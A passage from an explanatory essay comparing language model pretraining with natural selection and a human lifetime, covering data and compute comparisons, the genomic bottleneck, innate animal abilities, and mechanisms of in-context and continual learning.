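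Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They started with an ordinary model whose size and number of passes over the data were already tuned. They then raised weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The ordinary method would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match the average of five such models with 1.4 billion weights each. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised that figure to 5.17 times.

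*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) went further with 1.8-billion-weight models and only 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child encounters. The researchers saved many versions of the model during training, taught each one partly from the predictions of the one before, and combined them. After 960 total passes over the tokens, the combination performed as well as a reference method would with 12.9 times the data.

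Pretraining therefore uses so much data partly by choice, because developers had plenty of text and limited computation. A factor of 12.9 is still small next to 150,000, and all of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights, also warns that the best results can require too many sequential training steps to be practical.

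Byrnes objects that such tricks are "somewhat off-topic" when the purpose is to compare models with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still care about that number even if someone showed that the program needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally. People who are replaying a memory aren't paying attention to the world, so replay takes time they could have spent on new experience. If replay is counted, the models in *q0* processed 96 billion tokens, and nearly all of the apparent saving disappears.

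The right count depends on the purpose of the comparison. The 100 million matters to someone running out of text, but the 96 billion is the one to use when asking whether the learning procedure is as good as the brain's, and Byrnes seems right about that. He adds that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author sees a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing algorithm, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience.

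EfficientZero V2, a learner with no evolutionary history, beats the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. But in Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000.

### Counting computation instead

Besides text, we can compare how much computation goes into a mind. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation used by various biological processes. These estimates are known as biological anchors. For a lifetime, Cotra assumed a brain performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. For evolution, Cotra added up the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history,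 at about 10²⁵ operations a second for roughly a billion years, for a total of about 10⁴¹. Both totals are very rough, since estimates of the brain's speed alone differ by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so we can place some models on the same scale. The row for the largest model below is based on Patel's guess of 5 trillion weights for a leading model and an assumed 50 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the true figure could be ten times lower.

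| Process | Operations | Compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM baseline, 100 million words | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About a millionth |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 10²¹ | About a thousandth |
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| Leading model, on Patel's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,500 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ times |

Comparing computation gives a very different result from comparing data. Llama 3 was trained on 150,000 times as many words as a child hears, but on Cotra's figures it used only about six times the computation of a lifetime. Even the leading model used about 3 orders of magnitude more computation than a lifetime and 14 orders of magnitude less than evolution.

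The BabyLM models are at the other extreme, with about as many words as a child gets but perhaps a millionth of a person's computation. Their failures therefore do not show that a network needs evolution's help to learn from 100 million words. Gul and colleagues make a similar point in explaining why they limit passes over the data but not computation. They note that, by some estimates, entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain has available.

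The amount of computation per word may be a simpler reason that language models need so much data. A person's 10²⁴ operations, spread over 400 million words, are 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per word. Llama 3 used about 4 × 10¹¹ per token, some 6,000 times less. The comparison overstates the brain's computation per word, because most of what a brain does has nothing to do with words, but a learner that does so little computation per word could be expected to need more words.

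### Does the hunger end when pretraining does?

If models need trillions of tokens because they have to build what evolution gives a baby, then giving them some structure in advance should reduce the text they need. The LessWrong post describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues tried something like this. Before showing a network any text, they trained it on 160 million tokens of shifting patterns on a grid, each generated by a hidden rule that the network had to work out. The network then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one starting from random weights. It also did better than a network that had first read ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. So some of what pretraining supplies is general structure that has nothing to do with language, as the evolution comparison would predict. But the reduction is small, and grid patterns are a very crude replacement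 for what a baby inherits.

Patel has since sharpened the objection he put to Amodei about paid practice environments. If the trillions of tokens are a model's way of catching up with evolution, the pretrained model should need about as little training to learn a new skill as an educated adult does, and Patel says it needs more. AI companies pay hundreds of specialists to produce examples for a single skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would attempt it once or twice. "You don't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language", he writes. The LessWrong post replies that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. Both observations are fair, because models learn quickly from what is in the prompt but slowly when the learning has to go into the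 weights. That slowness persists long after pretraining should have supplied any equivalent of what humans inherit from evolution.

Pretraining learns less from a given amount of experience than a child does, but far more than natural selection does. Llama 3's training text contains as many words as are heard in 150,000 childhoods. On Worden's estimate of about one bit per generation, natural selection would gain at most 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, in 150,000 generations. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, the gain would be 19 megabytes. With 150,000 childhoods' worth of words, gradient descent produced a model that can discuss most subjects in a library.

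The data gap is therefore good evidence that models do not learn the way children do, and some evidence that pretraining builds things a child is born with. We can't use the gap to estimate how much it builds, because plentiful text, scarce computation and a much wider range of knowledge also widen the gap. The gap also doesn't show how precisely pretraining shapes goals, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A process can shape goals precisely or badly whether it needs a lot of data or a little.

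## How much of what people know is built in by evolution?

If babies are born with much of what adults know about objects, faces and language, pretraining has to supply much of what evolution gives people. If they are born mainly with a good way of learning and a set of drives, most of what a model learns from text corresponds to what a child learns from experience. Psychologists have argued over this for generations, but the size of the genome rules out one answer.

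### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has one of four values, so it can hold at most two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 775 megabytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), estimated how much space a complete wiring list for the brain would need. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the whole list needs

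10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

A list of all the connections between neurons in a human brain would take up about 600,000 times as much information as the genome could hold, even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain. The list would also leave out how strong each connection is.

A small animal's genome is large enough to specify all the connections between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so recording which ones connect to which takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

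The genome must encode every innate human ability, yet it holds far less information than the brain. Zador calls this limit a "genomic bottleneck". A small genome can still encode rules for wiring the brain. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also find their targets by the molecules on other cells' surfaces, and development can repeat one circuit design many times across the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed layer in the middle of an image-generating network. No single part of that layer stands for an ear or a wheel, but the network can decode the whole layer into a picture.

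Rules like these can specify which brain regions connect to which, how quickly each one learns and at what age, and which events are rewarding. They can also specify some complete behaviours. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of swallowing, which nobody has to learn, even though it uses dozens of muscles in a precise order and in step with breathing.

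Even so, 775 megabytes could hold a lot of knowledge. The 100 million words that a 12-year-old has heard would take up only about 600 megabytes as plain text. But Worden estimates that two million years of human evolution added at most 10 kilobytes. If that is right, any large body of innate knowledge would have to be much older than our species, and we would share it with other animals.

### What animals can do at birth

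Other animals do seem to be born with a lot of what they know. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

Deer mice provide better evidence because researchers have separated inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and layouts. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

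Other things being equal, evolution should favour innate abilities over learned ones. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and another that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when the world changes too quickly for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are. Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. A young rat's brain starts to form a map of its surroundings the first time it leaves the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate even though each map is learned.

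Zador concluded that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning" for the training of artificial networks, because this training has to find regularities that animals get partly from their ancestors. Amodei took a similar position on language models in 2026. But Zador's best examples are mice, spiders and horses, and he calls humans an outlier, spending perhaps more time learning than any other animal.

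### Squeezing a network through a genome

A genome that holds rules may still be too small to hold a useful skill. Zador and three colleagues tested this on artificial networks (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). A large network did a task, and a much smaller one, the "genome", generated the large network's weights. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them.

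The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the large one's weights. They reset the large network's weights to the small one's approximation and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the simplest task. Finally, they tested the large network with the weights the small one had produced, before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before practice | Score of a fully trained network |
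|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent in every row. On the video game BeamRider, the network kept nearly all of its skill even when compressed about 3,500-fold.

Compression also changed how networks solved a problem. The researchers rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned plenty of reward. Networks built from a compressed genome ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger. The compressed genome may have been too small to encode odd tricks that work in only one setting.

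The compressed networks began with an advantage but improved no faster than the others. A genome made for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. The genome made for photographs was more useful, and on pictures of house numbers it gave the same head start as copying every weight, with 92 times less information.

The experiment shows that a small genome can hold a skill, but not that natural selection would find such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout and fed what each large network learned back into the genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Their 3,500-fold compression is also far short of the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would require. Larger networks might compress further, because in this scheme the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. In a follow-up on two other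 tasks, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), compressed networks also coped better than ordinary ones as the tasks became more complex.

### What people bring to a new game

Adults learn new tasks quickly, which seems to suggest built-in knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measures how much of that speed depends on familiar cues, using a game with ladders, spikes, a pink monster, a key and a door. The researchers told players to finish quickly but did not explain the goal. A new group of 120 people played each version, and the versions below differ only in appearance.

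| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream instead of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
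| All of these kinds of cue hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and they moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

Familiar visual cues explain only part of the human advantage. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning program designed to explore needed about 4 million in both cases, so people were still about 600 times more efficient without the cues. They still knew that things fall and that games have goals, and they may also learn better than the program.

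Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so at least some of this knowledge comes from experience. Dubey and colleagues compare their results with studies of infants. By about two months, babies expect an object to hold together and move as a whole. They group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly until around 18 to 24 months. The cues players struggled most without are roughly the ones babies learn to use first.

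This order would make sense if evolution had built in the most general expectations, but also if babies learn them, since almost everything a baby sees shows how objects behave. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge helps adults, but not where that knowledge came from.

### A brain that mostly starts from scratch

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only by learning. This part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, do useful work from birth.

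In Byrnes's account, the genome still designs the learning algorithm and the reward signals, so the mind is not a blank slate. He imagines a bird that is born able to recognize a good song but not to sing one. It practises until its own song sounds good to it, and every bird of the species ends up singing properly. The song is innate in the everyday sense, although each bird has to learn how to produce it.

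If Byrnes is right, whatever a newborn does well must come from the brainstem, the hypothalamus and a few smaller regions. That is plausible for some impressive behaviour. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds, and it connects directly to one that makes them run. A colt's first steps could come from similar circuits. Byrnes also cites the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

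The evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even when a young baby can clearly do something, it may have learned how. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and that learning could begin in the womb.

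Chen and Macosko support the same division with recent catalogues of the cells in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have many more kinds of neuron. Chen and Macosko think the learning regions grew by repeating a few standard parts, whereas each innate drive or reflex needed its own specialised cells. This would explain how the human cortex could grow to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The catalogues don't prove that the cortex starts out useless, since evolution could wire the same kinds of cell in different ways.

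Zador and Byrnes disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept that a rat inherits the ability to make maps and learns the maps themselves. Zador thinks the cortex also has some innate content, such as circuits for processing faces. But evolution can ensure that people learn something without storing it in the genome. If a simple circuit in the brainstem turns a baby's eyes towards faces, the cortex will get plenty of examples to learn from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a broader version of this idea, in which evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, each teaching part of the cortex what the animal will need.

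### Learning words from one child's experience

One way to test how much knowledge has to be innate is to train a network only on a child's experience. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University tried this with video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, they trained a fairly generic model on still frames from 61 hours of video and transcripts of the speech. When given a word and four pictures from the footage, the model chose the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It could also recognise many objects in new pictures.

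Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped make the recordings, had thought learning a word's meaning required special built-in machinery, and the result changed her mind. But the study tested only nouns for physical objects. The model was good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room", and children don't show this pattern.

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, had far more data. They recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day and analysed eight children, each of whom heard between 6 and 27 million words. For each child, they trained a network with random starting weights on the speech that child heard, in its original order. At the end of each simulated day, the network replayed some speech from earlier days. It found sound units close to English phonemes and learned thousands of words at roughly the child's pace.

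This is strong evidence that the sounds of words can be learned without innate knowledge of English or any other language. It doesn't show the same for meanings, because the researchers counted a word as learned once the network could reliably predict its sequence of sounds, whereas parents reported whether the child understood the word. The researchers also replaced the noisy recordings with clean artificial speech, and needed three adjustable settings, including the amount of replay, to match the different speeds at which the children learned.

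### Giving a network a head start

Other researchers have added an innate prior to a network to see whether it learns faster. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used meta-learning, which means training a network to be easy to train.

They generated 25,000 artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. One might consist of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Simple rules were more common than complicated ones, and this preference for simplicity was the prior they wanted the network to have. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings and measured its errors on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. Each language is analogous to a lifetime, and adjusting the starting weights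 is analogous to evolution.

The researchers then tested the network on 56 new languages. It learned them almost as efficiently as a symbolic program designed for such rules, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. On 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the prior barely reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word, from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when a much smaller network had only a thirty-second of the text, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The prior also improved the handling of nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room".

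McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages, and it worked much worse than meta-learning. They explain that a model acquires information from pretraining, but acquires a way of learning from meta-learning. If evolution mainly shaped how people learn, then pretraining is an indirect way to get the same result.

Critics doubt that the network acquired a prior at all. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that it instead got a good starting point, which nothing preserves as training continues. When they trained the network for longer, its errors on new strings went up. They also tested a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. With 1,000 examples, the network ended strings in the right place only up to 38 As, and 100,000 examples raised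 this limit to just 45. The symbolic program had learned the rule, so it would be right for any number of As. A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, rejects the conclusion that the network learned English rapidly.

These objections are convincing, and they show a difference between networks and people. Innate learning rules and drives keep operating throughout a person's life, while a network's starting weights no longer affect it once training has changed them.

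Another study, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used selection instead of gradient descent to find the starting weights. The journal *eLife* published this preprint with its reviews. Each generation of networks trained briefly on a task, and the best three passed on their starting weights with small random changes. After 4,000 generations, the networks still did the task badly when trained briefly, but they learned it very quickly when trained for longer. Shuvaev and colleagues had found the opposite, a better start without faster learning, so either benefit can occur without the other.

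One reviewer objected that the networks in the preprint inherit every weight, which is more than a human genome could encode. This reviewer wanted a comparison that repeated the short training and random changes without selection, to see whether selection had contributed anything. The reviewer also thought a single task was too narrow, since evolution prepares animals for many. The other reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery of earlier work and very close to the technique McCoy and Griffiths used.

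### What pretraining could be replacing

Pretraining can plausibly take the place of evolution in supplying general expectations about structure, such as that patterns repeat and nest inside one another. Babies may be born with some of these expectations. The experiment in which training on grid patterns sped up later language learning suggests that networks benefit from having them early. Pretraining also teaches a model that keys open doors and that spikes are dangerous, but people learn these things as children, so in these cases pretraining replaces individual experience.

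Most of what pretraining puts into a model must be of this second kind, because a genome is too small to hold that much. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 180 human genomes. Even if only a tenth of that space holds anything useful, that tenth is 18 times what a person could inherit. So pretraining is mostly like individual learning in content, and the comparison with evolution fits only the general procedures that pretraining builds.

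Drives are different from knowledge. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, along with hunger and thirst. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or the experience of social isolation.

A pretrained model has processed a lot of text about loneliness and can predict what a lonely person will say. But pretraining uses only one error signal, which works the same way for a letter to a friend as for a tax form. Nothing in that signal makes company rewarding or cruelty unpleasant. The model learns from a detailed record of how people with social drives behave, and it can imitate them. Post-training adds a reward function, but the model still has no built-in equivalent of the drives that every healthy child brings to an upbringing.

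## Is in-context learning a model's equivalent of a lifetime?

If pretraining corresponds to natural selection, it has to produce a model that keeps learning while its weights stay fixed, as people keep learning while their genes stay fixed. Patel proposes that in-context learning fills this role. Whether the comparison holds depends on how in-context learning works and on what happens to what the model has learned when the prompt ends.

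### Learning from a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Without the first two lines, "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw" would fit just as well. Two examples are enough to establish that a nationality should come next, even though the prompt never states that the task is to give one and no weights change.

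GPT-3 already had Curie's nationality in its weights, so the prompt only determined which fact to produce. Other prompts supply something new, such as the meaning of an invented word. People learn a great deal that is new to them over a lifetime, so the comparison is much weaker if models can only retrieve what is already in their weights.

### Why predicting text produces a learner

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that this ability must appear in any model that predicts text well. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on artificial text from two sources. The word after "Mr." is always "Dursley" in one source and always "Wonka" in the other. The rest of the text is filler, and each training sequence is equally likely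 to come from either source.

Before a name has appeared, a model can do no better than give each of the two names a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. After that the right name is certain, and the loss can fall to zero. To achieve this, a network has to look back at the earlier text, because the right name differs from one sequence to the next and storing how often each name follows "Mr." isn't enough. The trained networks did look back, since they were unsure of the first name and confident about later ones.

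The general argument is short. The loss on a sequence of *L* tokens is the sum of the losses at each position, and the lowest possible loss at a position is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier tokens are known:

minimum loss = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_L

Here *h*₅, for example, is the average uncertainty about the fifth token given the first four. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, more context can never raise this average, so each *h* is no larger than the one before. Any type of network that is close to the minimum must therefore predict later tokens better than early ones, wherever the early ones help predict what follows.

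Riechers and colleagues could also predict how fast the learning would go. In another experiment, each sequence recorded the tosses of one coin from a large bag of coins with different biases. The model had to estimate the bias from the tosses so far. After ℓ tosses, its loss should exceed that of a model that knew the coin by about

1 / (2ℓ)

That is 0.005 after 100 tosses and 0.0025 after 200, and the trained networks came close to this curve.

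So in-context learning is less mysterious than it seemed in 2020. Gradient descent favours it because it lowers the loss, much as natural selection favours learning where it helps animals survive. But the proof only covers prompts that resemble the training data. It doesn't show how well a model will learn something unlike that data, which is where a lifetime of learning is most useful.

### How the network does it

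The main explanations of the mechanism date from 2021 to 2023. One concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information forward from earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A "previous-token head" has marked each token with the one before it, so C is marked as following B. When the model reaches the second B, an "induction head" searches for a token with that mark, finds C and makes C more probable as the next token. The rule works for any tokens, even random sequences that never occurred in training.

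Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early, at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, and one-layer models never showed this change. When the researchers altered the network to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, however, the evidence was only correlational. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a later study by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models relied mainly on "function-vector" heads, which represent the task as a whole, such as "give the nationality". Induction heads may be an earlier stage in the development of function-vector heads.

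Xie and colleagues started from what the model has to work out. In their account, every document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and a model has to infer it to predict the text. It then treats a prompt in the same way:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

If "nationality" and "occupation" start out equally likely and each example fits nationality ten times better, the odds after Einstein and Gandhi are 100 to 1 in favour of nationality. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the odd format. Language models seem to follow Bayes' rule only approximately. A Bayesian's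 current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more example, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement.

The third explanation is the one that led Karpathy to doubt that in-context learning and gradient descent are so different. Take a prompt with pairs of numbers *x* and *y* related by *y* = *wx*, where *w* is unknown. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

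*w* = η × (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …)

The prediction for a new input *x* is then

*wx* = η × (*y*₁ × *x*₁*x* + *y*₂ × *x*₂*x* + …)

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and a simple attention layer can compute it. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, *w* is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents strong evidence that networks trained on simple regression problems learn this solution, and that deeper networks learn an accelerated version. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the details and argues that the networks use a faster method that also accounts for how the slope changes.

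These explanations are largely compatible, since Bayesian inference describes what a good answer would be and the other two describe mechanisms that could produce it. The regression experiments matter most for the comparison with a lifetime because they show that a network with fixed weights can fit a rule to new numbers, not just recognise a familiar task. However, the networks were small and the rules very simple.

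### A direct test of the analogy

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested whether biology can predict when a network will rely on its weights and when on its prompt. They compare in-weight learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. The classic example is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals released by predators, while a genetically identical flea in safe water doesn't.

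According to evolutionary theory, plasticity is useful when conditions change often and reliable cues indicate the current ones. When conditions are stable, a fixed trait is better because it avoids the drawbacks of staying flexible. A plastic trait can also become fixed, which biologists call genetic assimilation. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which gave some of them wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and eventually their descendants developed such wings without the heat.

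Ku and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers each, on two tasks. In the first, the network saw ten points from a wave and had to predict the height of the wave at another position. The wave was

*f*(*x*) = *A* sin(*x* + φ)

where *A* sets its height and φ shifts it sideways. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the ten points. They controlled stability by changing the wave after every training step:

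new *A* and φ = α × (old *A* and φ) + (1 − α) × (random *A* and φ)

With α = 0 each step brought an unrelated wave, and with α = 1 the wave never changed.

The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network received two labelled images and then had to classify a third, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. It could copy the label from the prompt or use the label it had learned for that character in training. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ, from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Stability depended on γ, the probability that a character kept its hidden label from one step to the next. The researchers report this as α = 2γ − 1, where 1 still means no change.

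To find out which strategy a network was using, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task. They measured the error of its prediction against the answer implied by the prompt (*E*_context) and against the answer implied by training (*E*_weights), and calculated

preference score = *E*_weights / (*E*_context + *E*_weights)

If the error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the training answer, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the network relies on the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

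The results of 819 training runs mostly matched the biology:

| Training conditions | Strategy after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Stable task | In-weight learning, with a steep shift as α approached 1 |
| Changing task, reliable prompts | In-context learning |
| Stable Omniglot labels, perfect prompts | In-context learning, contrary to the biological prediction |

In Omniglot, stability hardly mattered until α passed about 0.95. Below that, the reliability of the prompt decided the outcome, probably because labels changed so often that gradient descent had little time to store them. At α = 0.95, a label flips with probability 0.025 at each step, or about once every 40 steps.

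Networks also changed strategy during training. With stable Omniglot labels, they began by copying from the prompt and gradually moved to remembered labels, as in genetic assimilation. With waves at α = 0.8, they first relied on an approximate wave stored in the weights and only later learned to use the points in the prompt. Ku and colleagues attribute both shifts to how hard each strategy is to learn. Attention heads can easily match two images, while memorising 1,623 labels is slow. For waves, fitting a new one to ten points requires a more complicated circuit than storing a single wave.

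They checked this by adding up the loss during training in conditions that forced networks to use one strategy or the other. Networks first adopted the strategy with the lower total. They then made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. With nearly stable labels and prompts that were 95 percent reliable, this reversed the order, so networks relied on their weights first, with scores below 0.2, and switched to the prompt later.

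The exception to the biological pattern occurred when the Omniglot prompts were perfectly reliable. Theory predicts that plasticity will disappear in a completely stable environment because maintaining it takes resources, but these networks kept copying from the prompt. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising the labels was too demanding to be worthwhile. The first suggestion is plausible because a transformer's attention layers run on every input anyway, while an animal has to grow and feed the tissue that lets it adapt.

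These experiments show that the evolution analogy can lead to correct and quite detailed predictions about training. The results also fit ordinary text, where the capital of France stays the same but every novel has new characters. But they are only weak evidence for evolution over individual learning, because people also memorise a friend's birthday and look up train times, for much the same reasons. Any learner with one slow and one fast way of storing information might show this pattern, and Ku and colleagues say explicitly that they are comparing functions, not mechanisms.

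### What remains when the prompt ends

A model's in-context learning disappears with the context, whereas a *Daphnia* keeps the helmet it has grown and a person who learns to swim can still swim the next summer. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A transformer's attention layers hold the current context, and its other layers hold what it learned in training, but those other layers don't store anything from the context.

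In a healthy brain, new memories begin to stabilise soon after learning, and during sleep the brain replays recent experience and gradually moves it into longer-term storage. The obvious way to copy this would be to keep running gradient descent on everything a deployed model reads. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, known since 1989, in which training a network on new material damages what it could do before.

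*Nested Learning* treats the missing connection as a design choice. It describes a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own stream of data and its own speed. Attention adapts at every token, while the other layers adapt during pretraining and then stop. On this view, pretraining is itself in-context learning with the entire training corpus as the context, and training differs from use only because developers cut the connection between the fast process and the slow one.

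Both processes are called "in-context learning", but that doesn't show that they work alike, and Ku and colleagues found that networks use them under very different conditions. The comparison to a lifetime is more useful for understanding the separation between the inner and outer loop. This separation is a lasting feature of biology but only a current practice in AI, because a developer can write a conversation's contents into a model's weights. Amodei's range from evolution to immediate reaction fits this view well, since it also treats the stages as points on a scale.

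Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle, with blocks that update at different rates, so that some hold recent information and others change slowly. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from a partly different team, adds an offline phase. The model periodically activates unused weights, and this enlarged version is trained to imitate the smaller one, which still has the recent information. It then "dreams", generating its own practice material and learning from it by reinforcement. Both papers report better continual learning, which is the ability to learn a series of tasks without losing earlier skills, but the second calls its method a proof of concept. In October 2026, two of the second paper's researchers wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* that deployed models "remain largely static".

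### Memory outside the model

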